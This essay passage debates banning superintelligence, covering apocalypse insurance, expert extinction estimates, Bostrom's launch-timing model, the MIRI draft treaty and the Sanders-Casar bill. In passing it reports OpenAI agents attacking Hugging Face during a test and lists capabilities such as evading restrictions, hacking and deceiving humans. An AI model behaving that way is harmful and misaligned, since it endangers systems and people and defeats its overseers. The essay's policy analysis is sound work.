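Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, has proposed a version of paying everyone in advance, which he calls "apocalypse insurance", in answer to people who think that asking for an AI shutdown contradicts a belief in free markets. A libertarian may object when a neighbour's factory covers her child in lead dust, and the standard libertarian remedy is to make the factory's owner pay for the damage. If the damage could exceed everything he owns, he should carry insurance. Otherwise he keeps the profits but leaves his neighbours with the losses he can't cover, which Soares regards as a form of theft.

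Ordinary insurance can't cover the end of the world, because nobody would survive to make a claim. An insurer would sell Alice a policy against destroying it for almost nothing. Soares would instead have Alice pay each person she endangers before she starts, in exchange for permission to take the risk. If the risk were small and the profits large, some price would suit everyone. Alice could not go ahead if she couldn't afford it.

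The following figures are purely illustrative. Suppose a project has a 10 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and each life is worth $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The expected liability is

0.1 × 8 billion × $10 million = $8 quadrillion,

which is about 70 times what the world produces in a year. If the chance is one in a million, the liability is $80 billion, less than the largest technology companies together spend on data centres in a year.

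| Chance of killing everyone | Expected liability | Payment to each person |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | $8 quadrillion | $1 million |
| 1 per cent | $800 trillion | $100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $8 trillion | $1,000 |
| 1 in a million | $80 billion | $10 |

Developers who could raise $1 trillion between them could afford to proceed only if the chance was below one in 80,000. Doubling or halving the value placed on a life changes that limit by a factor of two, while people's estimates of the danger differ by a factor of thousands. The principle therefore either forbids the project outright or permits it in return for a small payment to each person, depending almost entirely on the size of a danger that nobody can measure.

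The value of a life is also less reliable than it looks, because economists infer it from small risks, such as the extra pay that workers want for a slightly more dangerous job. Many people who would accept $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 chance of death would refuse $1 million for a 1-in-10 chance. Soares mentions other complications. Developers might pay partly with shares in the wealth that AI creates, and somebody would have to decide what developers owed to future people who will never exist if everyone dies.

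Soares doesn't expect any of this to happen. In the world he would prefer, people who refused to pay would lose their trading partners rather than face prison. Since no such system exists, he supports a shutdown enforced by states as a last resort. His argument still gives readers who share Huemer's doubts about governments a second way to justify restraint.

### What the experts estimate

Researchers have produced many estimates of the risk from AI. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean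 to 16.2 per cent. AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that three of four differently worded questions gave medians of about 5 per cent and the other gave 10. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), cites the same survey's finding that 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

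Individual estimates cover almost the whole range. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun at below 0.01 per cent, Hinton at 10 to 20 per cent, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano at 46 per cent and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9 per cent. Some recent estimates from people who have worked inside the laboratories are also high. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk at about 50 per cent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

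Some of these people are forecasting different things. Disempowerment could leave everyone alive, and Williams's figure assumes that governments do nothing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* used a more precise question in May and June 2026, about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly and 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. So people disagree about the danger partly because they disagree about how capable AI will become.

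Estimates also depend on who is asked. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median of about 50 per cent beforehand, probably because worried people are more likely to attend. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes putting the survey question to 241 models from 33 developers. The models learned from text that includes the human debate, so their answers are better evidence of what people have written than of what will happen.

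### Why nobody can check the estimates

If a weather forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about ten of them. Nobody can check extinction forecasts this way, because humanity has never died out, and if it does, nobody will be left to check them.

Failing that, we can check whether people who are good at other forecasts agree about this one. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people, including experts on particular dangers, such as AI or nuclear war, and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting many kinds of events. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers hoped argument and cash prizes would bring the two groups' views closer, but they remained apart. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in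 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had done equally well overall. Their record therefore gives no reason to trust one group over the other about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists as an open question whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead also hold different views about long-term risks.

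Experts who build a technology can still misjudge its dangers. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recalls Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific in 1954. The designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the blast. More than a thousand people were seriously exposed to the fallout, which killed some of them, though the number of deaths is disputed.

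Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg drew a general lesson from errors of this kind in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A calculated risk is only as good as the reasoning behind it, so the full estimate should be

(chance of disaster if the reasoning is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance of disaster if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed).

A person might calculate a risk of 0.01 per cent but allow a 1 per cent chance that his reasoning is flawed, in which case he would defer to the survey median of 5 per cent. His full estimate is then about 0.06 per cent, six times his original figure. By the same correction, a pessimist who starts at 99.9 per cent and allows a 10 per cent chance of error should come down to about 90 per cent. The correction narrows the range of estimates, but they remain very far apart.

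### Coercing people with lower estimates

Suppose a developer has thought hard about the danger of superintelligence and honestly believes the risk is one in a million. A legislator who believes it is 10 per cent proposes to imprison him if he continues. Neither is being unreasonable, and there is no record of past superintelligences to settle their disagreement.

A developer's sincere belief that his work is safe doesn't give him the right to decide for the people he puts at risk. A driver who feels safe after a bottle of whisky is still guilty, because the law judges him by what a reasonable person would have thought. But courts can apply that standard to drivers because crash statistics show that drunk driving is dangerous. Reasonable people still disagree about the danger of AI, so a legislator's own estimate of the risk isn't enough to show that the developer is careless.

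She might average the estimates. If half the experts say 10 per cent and half say 0.01 per cent, the ordinary average is just over 5 per cent. Optimists will object that this is roughly half the pessimists' estimate. The geometric mean, which gives equal weight to being ten times too high and ten times too low, is about 0.3 per cent. On the illustrative figures above, the two averages imply liabilities of $4 quadrillion and about $250 trillion. Developers could pay neither, so the argument for a ban does not require accepting the most frightening estimates, provided she gives the pessimists some weight and leaves out the benefits of AI.

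The developer can still expect something in return for having to live by an average he rejects. The legislator should say what evidence would change the law, and let him produce it. If he is right that AI is safe, such evidence ought to accumulate, and the ban will delay his work rather than end it. But the promise to reconsider is empty if he can't gather the evidence lawfully, as when the only convincing evidence would come from building the forbidden system.

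### Who has to prove their case

When nobody can establish how likely a harm is, the decision can depend heavily on which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The precautionary principle favours those who want protection. In its mild form, which governments adopted at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A stronger version requires people who want to do something potentially dangerous to show first that it is safe. American law has treated new drugs this way since 1938, and aviation regulators expect the designers of an airliner to show that a catastrophic failure will occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Supporters of a ban argue that an AI system that might kill everyone should have to meet a standard at least as high as an airliner's.

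On the opposing view, freedom is the default and anyone who wants to restrict it must prove the need. Nozick points out that an enormous number of actions slightly raise the risk to other people, and that a society which forbade them all would hardly be free. Nor, on this view, is a frightening possibility enough to justify a ban, because disasters are easy to imagine. In 2008 two men sued unsuccessfully in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth.

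The physicists had a good answer, however. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth with more energy than the collider for billions of years without destroying it. AI developers have no comparable record, and several of them share the fear. That seems enough to shift the burden of proof. Someone who proposes a ban should first have to show that the danger is credible, by describing how it could come about and finding informed people who take it seriously. The developers should then have to answer her, especially since they hold most of the evidence. One libertarian reader of Soares's proposal compared them to a man building a nuclear reactor in his neighbourhood. If he refuses to explain his precautions or let anyone inspect them, his neighbours have good reason to assume the worst.

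In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein raises a harder objection to the strong precautionary principle. Restrictions also carry risks, so a rule against anything not proven safe would forbid the restrictions too. If AI could save lives, a ban may kill people, and its supporters can't prove that it won't. They usually reply that a delay can be reversed while extinction can't. That is true for humanity as a whole, but the deaths of patients during the delay can't be reversed either.

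### What waiting costs

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher whose earlier work did much to spread concern about superintelligence, makes the fullest case for that patient in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes radically. He therefore rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, because a man who declines to play goes home healthy.

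His simplest model compares building superintelligence at once with never building it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. If it goes well, Bostrom assumes that medicine brings everyone's risk of dying down to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. With x as the chance of disaster, building it raises life expectancy if

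(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting a 97 per cent risk, because people can also wait while researchers make AI safer. His next model weighs the people who die during each year of waiting against the fall in risk. Write m₀ for the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ for the rate after a successful launch, and r for the rate at which safety work shrinks the danger. Waiting is then worthwhile as long as the risk is above

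(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Bostrom sets m₀ at 1 in 40. If the danger shrinks by 10 per cent a year, the limit is about 19 per cent, and if it halves every year, about 3 per cent. His formula then gives these waiting times:

| Risk today | Danger shrinks 10 per cent a year | Danger halves every year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | launch now | 7 months |
| 20 per cent | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50 per cent | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
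| 80 per cent | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Very long waits make sense only when the danger is high and safety improves slowly but steadily. Waiting achieves little if safety hardly improves, and a long wait is unnecessary if it improves quickly.

More elaborate versions change the dates but not the general picture. People who care less about the distant future, or who dislike gambling with their lives, should wait somewhat longer. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, the wait should be shorter. Bostrom also expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the capability quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it widely. He warns that a badly designed pause could make things worse, for example by driving the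 work into military programmes or by becoming permanent, and that the apparatus needed to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarian rule.

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), which Bostrom cites, had already used this approach to reach the uncomfortable result that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who cared only about their own survival should accept even greater risks.

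### What the model leaves out

Bostrom's model overstates the harm of waiting because its death rate is too high. If one person in 40 died each year, the world would lose 200 million people annually, but the actual number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. The model gives everyone the same yearly chance of death, whereas most people with 40 years ahead of them are unlikely to die soon. With the actual death rate in the same formula, and the danger shrinking by 10 per cent a year, waiting is worthwhile at any risk above about 6 per cent, rather than 19 per cent. This correction holds only for the first few years, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but most proposals for a pause concern those years.

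The average also obscures a conflict between people's interests. On this formula, an 80-year-old with a 5 per cent chance of dying within the year should prefer an immediate launch at any risk up to about 32 per cent. A healthy ten-year-old in a rich country is less likely to die this year than she would be after a successful launch, so for now she loses almost nothing by waiting. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor gain most from speed, and argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier date. But if a launch went wrong, children would lose far more of the years they can already expect to live.

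The largest assumption is that superintelligence would soon rescue nearly everyone. Drugs take years to test and distribute, and many people die of diseases that doctors already know how to cure. Bostrom agrees that if ageing research succeeded without superintelligence, this could justify waiting as long as 50 years, but he doesn't estimate how likely such success is. A world that banned superintelligence could still use narrower AI to look for cures. A death therefore counts against a ban only if superintelligence would have prevented it and other medicine would not.

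Bostrom's model also deliberately counts only people who already exist, so the end of humanity counts as no worse than the sum of their deaths. Anyone who cares whether there are people in a thousand years will accept much less risk. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A reader in the *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* discussion on the forum LessWrong feared that people would quote the calculation to argue for speed, even though it assumes away nearly every moral and practical problem. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the paper's standpoint all things considered, but thinks it worth working out as one part of a fuller view.

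That is a fair defence, and the paper establishes that a ban has victims. An honest supporter of a ban has to count them, even if she ends up with a much longer delay than Bostrom does. But the paper doesn't establish that anyone may launch a superintelligence at a 19 per cent risk, or at 6 per cent, without the consent of the people put at risk. Even a surgeon who is sure that an operation would lengthen a patient's life needs the patient's consent.

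### Nobody has agreed

Few of the 8 billion people who would be exposed to superintelligence have been asked about it, and none of them can opt out. If an activity that might kill people needed the consent of each of them, one refusal would stop it. Some people would certainly refuse, and young children can't give valid consent. But nobody has asked the patients whether they would give up a possible cure either, and by the same rule a single patient could block a ban. Requiring unanimous consent therefore leads to the same deadlock as Gaus's test.

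On Nozick's account of boundaries, the people at risk have a stronger claim than the patients AI might help. Killing a person crosses her boundary, so she has a claim against anyone who might do it. A patient usually has no right to have a company invent a drug for him. A ban may stop a willing rescuer, as in the case of the drowning man, but AI developers may not rescue a patient by endangering his neighbours without their permission. Similarly, if a surgeon could save a patient only with a procedure that might spread a deadly infection through the town, the patient's consent would not be enough.

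This gives the person who refuses the risk a stronger claim than the person who wants the benefit, but not an absolute veto. Otherwise, one person could ground every plane that flies over her house. The smaller the risk and the more widely the benefits are shared, the more plausible it is that people would have agreed to it if asked. Reasonable people might well accept a one-in-a-million chance of extinction in return for an end to most disease. It is much harder to believe that they would all accept a one-in-ten chance, even if it were worth taking by Bostrom's arithmetic. Any agreement would also depend on trusting someone's estimate of the risk.

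In practice, governments consent on behalf of their citizens. A parliament can accept the danger of a nuclear power station for people who helped elect it and can vote it out. Bolivians don't elect the governments of the United States or China, yet they would share any risk of extinction that those governments accepted. They would also go without any cure that AI would have produced if those governments had not agreed to ban its development.

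## What a ban would forbid, and the freedom of research

Laws described as bans on superintelligence could restrict very different freedoms, from a company's freedom to release a finished system to a mathematician's freedom to publish a proof. Legislators have four main targets: releasing a model, training one above a compute threshold, owning a large cluster of chips, and doing or publishing research. In general, a rule that applies earlier in the process can prevent more danger but also restricts more harmless activity.

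### Four things a ban could forbid

A rule about release is the mildest kind, because it leaves a company free to build and study whatever it likes. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) describes a US Senate bill of this kind, which would require developers to give the Department of Energy information about a system before deploying it. But a system can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test.

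A compute threshold restricts what companies do with their machines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller ones would need no permission. People could go on using existing models, though nobody could retrain an old one with more than 10²³ calculations. The limit would rule out training models far short of superintelligence. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded it, and the trillion-parameter model described earlier would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ calculations, 120 times the limit. MIRI chose a low figure because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it.

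Limits on chips affect people who may never train a general-purpose model. The draft would require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s (a leading Nvidia chip when it appeared in 2022) to keep the chips in a declared and monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals but many university departments. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. A blunter bill, which Senator Sanders introduced in March 2026, would halt "the construction or upgrading of all new AI data center projects" until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The bill would stop a new data centre meant for medical research but let AI laboratories keep training in their existing ones.

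A ban on research limits what people may find out, teach and tell one another, and could end a whole profession. Research is also the hardest of the four to define, because an inspector has to interpret ideas rather than count chips.

### Why the MIRI draft restricts research

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI, who wrote the draft, concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They think it necessary because a compute threshold becomes weaker as training methods improve. They assume that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. A model that takes 10²⁴ calculations today would then take

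10²⁴ / 3ᵗ

after t years. This reaches 10²², the level at which monitoring begins, when 3ᵗ = 100, so

t = log 100 / log 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

After that, anyone could train the model legally without telling the authorities. Sixteen H100s would take about a week. A single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second would take nine and a half months, and after another 4.2 years the same chip would take three days. A model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today, and that the treaty is certainly meant to prevent, would fall below the 10²⁴ limit in 4.2 years and would no longer be monitored after 8.4.

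The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Their 95 per cent interval ran from 5 to 14 months, so the 4.2 years could be anywhere from 2.8 to 7.8. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed 7.2-fold by itself. Another invention with the same effect would shorten the 4.2 years to 2.4.

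Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that many past algorithmic gains appear only in very large models, and that small models have improved much more slowly. If so, the threshold would last longer than MIRI assumes, but it would still fail eventually at any steady rate of progress.

If the treaty's administrators instead lowered the threshold every year, they would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. Their case for restricting research therefore rests partly on liberty, since a few thousand specialists would lose some freedom so that everyone else could keep their computers private. That is a reasonable exchange if the restriction works. If the research continues in secret, the specialists will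 have lost some freedom and governments will want to inspect home computers anyway.

The draft also depends on governments acting early. It warns that once AI can do much of the work of AI development, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. In 2025 it reported no clear sign that models had reached that point. By November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because Anthropic used AI in its own research, as Reason reports. A ban on human researchers would not cover research done by AI, and extending the ban to cover it would require someone to check what people ask their models to do, which is more intrusive than anything in the draft.

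### Checking what researchers do

The MIRI draft agreement would restrict research into better methods for training general-purpose systems, methods for spreading training across many small sites, and advances in designing or making AI chips. It would not restrict research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models. An international office would classify restricted research as either controlled, which researchers could pursue under supervision, or prohibited. Countries would have to stop people from assisting prohibited research in any way, including by funding, teaching or publishing it.

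Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, perhaps with someone from the researcher's own government present, and track their employment. The officials could also place auditors in high-risk organisations. Intelligence services would look for secret projects, and whistleblowers would receive protection and, if they needed it, asylum. Contracts that forbade whistleblowers to speak, like the one Kokotajlo refused to sign, would be void.

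MIRI thinks this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. It estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, around a million work for the main hardware companies, and millions more have some technical knowledge of AI. The draft acknowledges that a handful of researchers might develop a completely different kind of AI on ordinary computers. The interviews would therefore work better on people at well-known laboratories, whom governments could watch in other ways, than on an unknown group with a new idea.

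They would also burden people who have done nothing wrong. A woman who left a laboratory in 2025, when her work was legal, might have to answer a foreign official's questions years later. States have sometimes eased such burdens with money. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. MIRI cites it as a model, and a similar scheme would partly compensate researchers who lose their profession.

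Money wouldn't make the ban's scope any clearer. The draft treaty covers research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). In an emergency, the treaty's director-general could change what is covered immediately, for up to 30 days without the approval of the United States and China. A researcher could ask for a ruling before she began, but she couldn't work out for herself whether her project was allowed.

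### The case for free inquiry

International law partly protects scientific freedom. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1966, commits the countries that ratify it to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". The same article, Article 15, recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, so patients could appeal to it as well as scientists. Article 4 allows limits on both rights if they are set out in law, are compatible with the nature of the rights, and serve only the general welfare in a democratic society. A narrow ban with published reasons could meet that standard, but a law that let an official forbid any project that worried him probably could not. China has ratified the covenant, while the United States has only signed it.

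The First Amendment gives American researchers stronger protection by limiting the government's power to restrict speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, sued over export rules that treated his encryption program as a weapon and required a licence to publish it. A federal appeals panel held in 1999 that his source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules in the meantime. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects code. But in 2001 a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

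On this reasoning Congress could probably limit training runs, because a run is conduct rather than speech, but would struggle to stop a researcher from publishing a paper about how to make one cheaper. In the nearest precedent, from 1979, a federal judge barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, which its writer had pieced together without access to secret documents. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, and the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the government may suppress such knowledge.

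The legal distinction matches a moral one. People can ignore a paper or argue against it, but they can't stop an escaped AI by arguing with it. The distinction weakens, however, when thousands of readers can turn a paper into a working system within a week.

Defenders of free inquiry also argue that nobody can know in advance what research will yield. The English mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940) that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory or relativity, or was likely to for many years. Physicists were already investigating the atomic bomb, and number theory later became the basis of much military encryption. In AI, Google researchers published the transformer in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages. Its central mechanism later helped AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predict the shapes of proteins, and two of AlphaFold's creators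 shared a Nobel Prize. An official who blocked the transformer in 2017 as a step towards superintelligence would also have blocked or delayed that work. The draft's exemption for medical research would not have covered the transformer, because it was not medical research at the time.

Safety research is just as hard to separate from the rest of AI research. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues published a method of training AI on people's judgments of its behaviour, partly hoping to make it do what people want. Laboratories later used the method to turn raw language models into products with hundreds of millions of users.

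These examples are good evidence that we would lose more from a research ban than its drafters expect. They don't show that research should be free, because surprises can also be harmful, as Hardy's were. In most of science the good surprises have far outweighed the bad ones, so freedom is a sensible default, but it is harder to defend in research where one bad surprise might kill everyone.

### Limits that scientists already accept

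Scientists already accept many restrictions, most of which limit how they may investigate rather than what they may learn. A doctor needs an ethics committee's approval before experimenting on patients. Only two laboratories in the world, one American and one Russian, may keep live smallpox virus, but other scientists are free to think about it. A cap on training runs resembles these rules because the experiment itself could go wrong. A ban on publishing better algorithms restricts knowledge, which has far fewer precedents.

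| Restriction | Who imposed it | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974–75 | Leading biologists | Yes, for the seven months before they replaced it with safety rules |
| Cloning a human being, since 1997 | Governments, through laws and limits on funding | So far; nobody has verified a birth |
| Editing genes that children inherit, since 2015 | Scientists first, with patchy national rules | No; one scientist broke it in 2018 |
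| Publishing nuclear research, since 1940 | Physicists and journals, then the US government | Partly; it slowed other countries down |
| Creating mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Scientists, by public appeal | Too early to tell |

In July 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because the results might spread disease. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied. The following February about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The moratorium was short and affected a small field. Hardly anyone lost money, since Genentech, which turned the technique into a business, was not founded until 1976.

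The agreement on editing inherited genes was weaker. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to create gene-edited babies before scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. Several American scientists had known of his plans and not reported them. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Researchers elsewhere have not openly followed him, so the norm survived, but a single breach of a ban on superintelligence might be irreversible.

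Human cloning has been easier to prevent, partly because it is difficult, unsafe for the child and useful to almost nobody. The recent appeal against creating mirror life has a similar advantage, because no company's revenue depends on mirror bacteria. These bacteria would consist of molecules that are mirror images of those in ordinary life, and might therefore evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards creating them, asked in the journal *Science* that nobody do so and that funders not pay for it. Their appeal leaves scientists free to make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

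Nuclear secrecy is the closest precedent for restricting ideas, and it began with scientists. In 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to keep their results on splitting the atom from Germany, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. American journals began to withhold such papers in 1940. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. In 1946 Congress made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even someone who has never worked for the government.

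In the 1960s the US government tested how effective this secrecy was by asking a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. They had a credible design in about three years. There are only nine nuclear powers mainly because plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to obtain. For AI, this suggests controlling chips and leaving ideas alone. MIRI has a good counterargument, that the amount of uranium a bomb needs doesn't fall threefold every year. If better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a dangerous model requires, controlling chips will not be enough.

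Scientists who bind themselves to a moratorium, as Berg's group did in 1974, don't threaten anyone with prison. A colleague who disagreed risked his reputation and perhaps his funding. Such a moratorium is a kind of collective conscientious refusal and needs much less justification than a law. But it leaves experts to judge the safety of their own work. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, decided that Harvard and MIT biologists should not make that judgment alone. It suspended the riskier DNA experiments there for several months while a panel of residents studied them, then allowed them under local rules.

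AI researchers have had less success at restraining themselves. None of the leading laboratories paused after FLI's 2023 letter. They had investors and rivals, which Berg's colleagues did not. That strengthens the case for a law, but it also means that the law would have to coerce AI researchers, whereas the biologists only had to persuade one another.

### Defining the crime: the Sanders-Casar bill

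A criminal law must define precisely what it forbids, whereas members of a voluntary moratorium can work with a loose definition because they can ask one another what they meant. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, shows how hard it is to draft a precise definition.

The bill's sponsors had already changed its definition once before introducing it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released when they announced the bill three weeks earlier, proposed to ban systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill as introduced covers systems that beat humans in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment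 of humanity. Individuals who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the summary calls "the corporate death penalty". Work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules, after which companies would need a charter.

*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* explains that the part about destroying humanity is flawed because a law has to act before the harm, and nobody can prove that a system could destroy humanity until it is too late to prosecute. The essay recommends forbidding concrete earlier steps, as nuclear treaties do. The MIRI draft defines superintelligence by the same outcome but adds a legal presumption that anyone who breaks its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. A prosecutor would then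 need to prove only the number of calculations used in training.

Sanders and Casar rely instead on "precursor" traits, which their bill defines as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six it lists include a system's ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, get round restrictions and hack into computers, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions. Under the bill, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits.

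Del Schlangen argues in Reason that this would outlaw AI already in use. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are on the list. Schlangen adds that the penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. If a court decided that any chatbot that can lie has the ability to deceive, the word "possess" would extend the law to small models that many people have downloaded to their laptops.

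The sponsors have answered mostly by describing what they want the bill to do. Casar said that it would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, he described the target as AI so powerful that people can no longer control it or turn it off, which is much narrower than the list of traits. The sponsors have a better reply in the September summary, under which the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A company might therefore keep a model after removing the forbidden trait, though no one knows how to remove a model's ability to deceive while leaving it able to write a novel.

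The sponsors could also accept the charge and argue that today's best models are dangerous enough to ban. Some people who build them might agree. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) quotes employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who support the bill. That position would be consistent, but the law would then be a ban on frontier AI and should be titled as one. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, objects that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science and lower the cost of living, and this objection would apply in full to such a ban.

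Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for AI regulation, opposes the bill for related reasons. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he accepts that a pause of several years may be necessary but objects to permanently banning all research into superhuman AI, a ban only Congress could undo. He also thinks the bill is naive about how hard it is to measure AI against humans, and that authoritarians could exploit this uncertainty. He prefers Aguirre's formula, under which developers could build more powerful systems once they had shown an independent authority, "with high assurance", that they could control them.

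Aguirre's formula puts the burden of proof on the developers and gives them a reason to invest in safety. It also means that the authority need not decide in advance which traits lead to superintelligence. But the authority would have to be able to recognise adequate proof, and Scher and colleagues deny that any regulator yet knows how to align an advanced AI with human values. If they are right, an honest authority would refuse every application, and the licence would work as a ban until the science improved. That seems better than a permanent prohibition, because researchers would know what they had to show.

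Some legislators want a narrower ban. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought might attract Republicans. When his interviewer asked how it would work, he referred to the larger bill, which uses the term once and never defines it. A workable version would have to specify how much of a laboratory's research may be left to AI, which already does a good deal of it.

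Any of these laws would bind only people within reach of American courts. Roll Call reports that some people in the technology industry oppose a compulsory pause in the United States without an international agreement. The Sanders-Casar bill would start the pause at once and require the new department to seek the agreement afterwards.

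## Whether a global ban needs a world government

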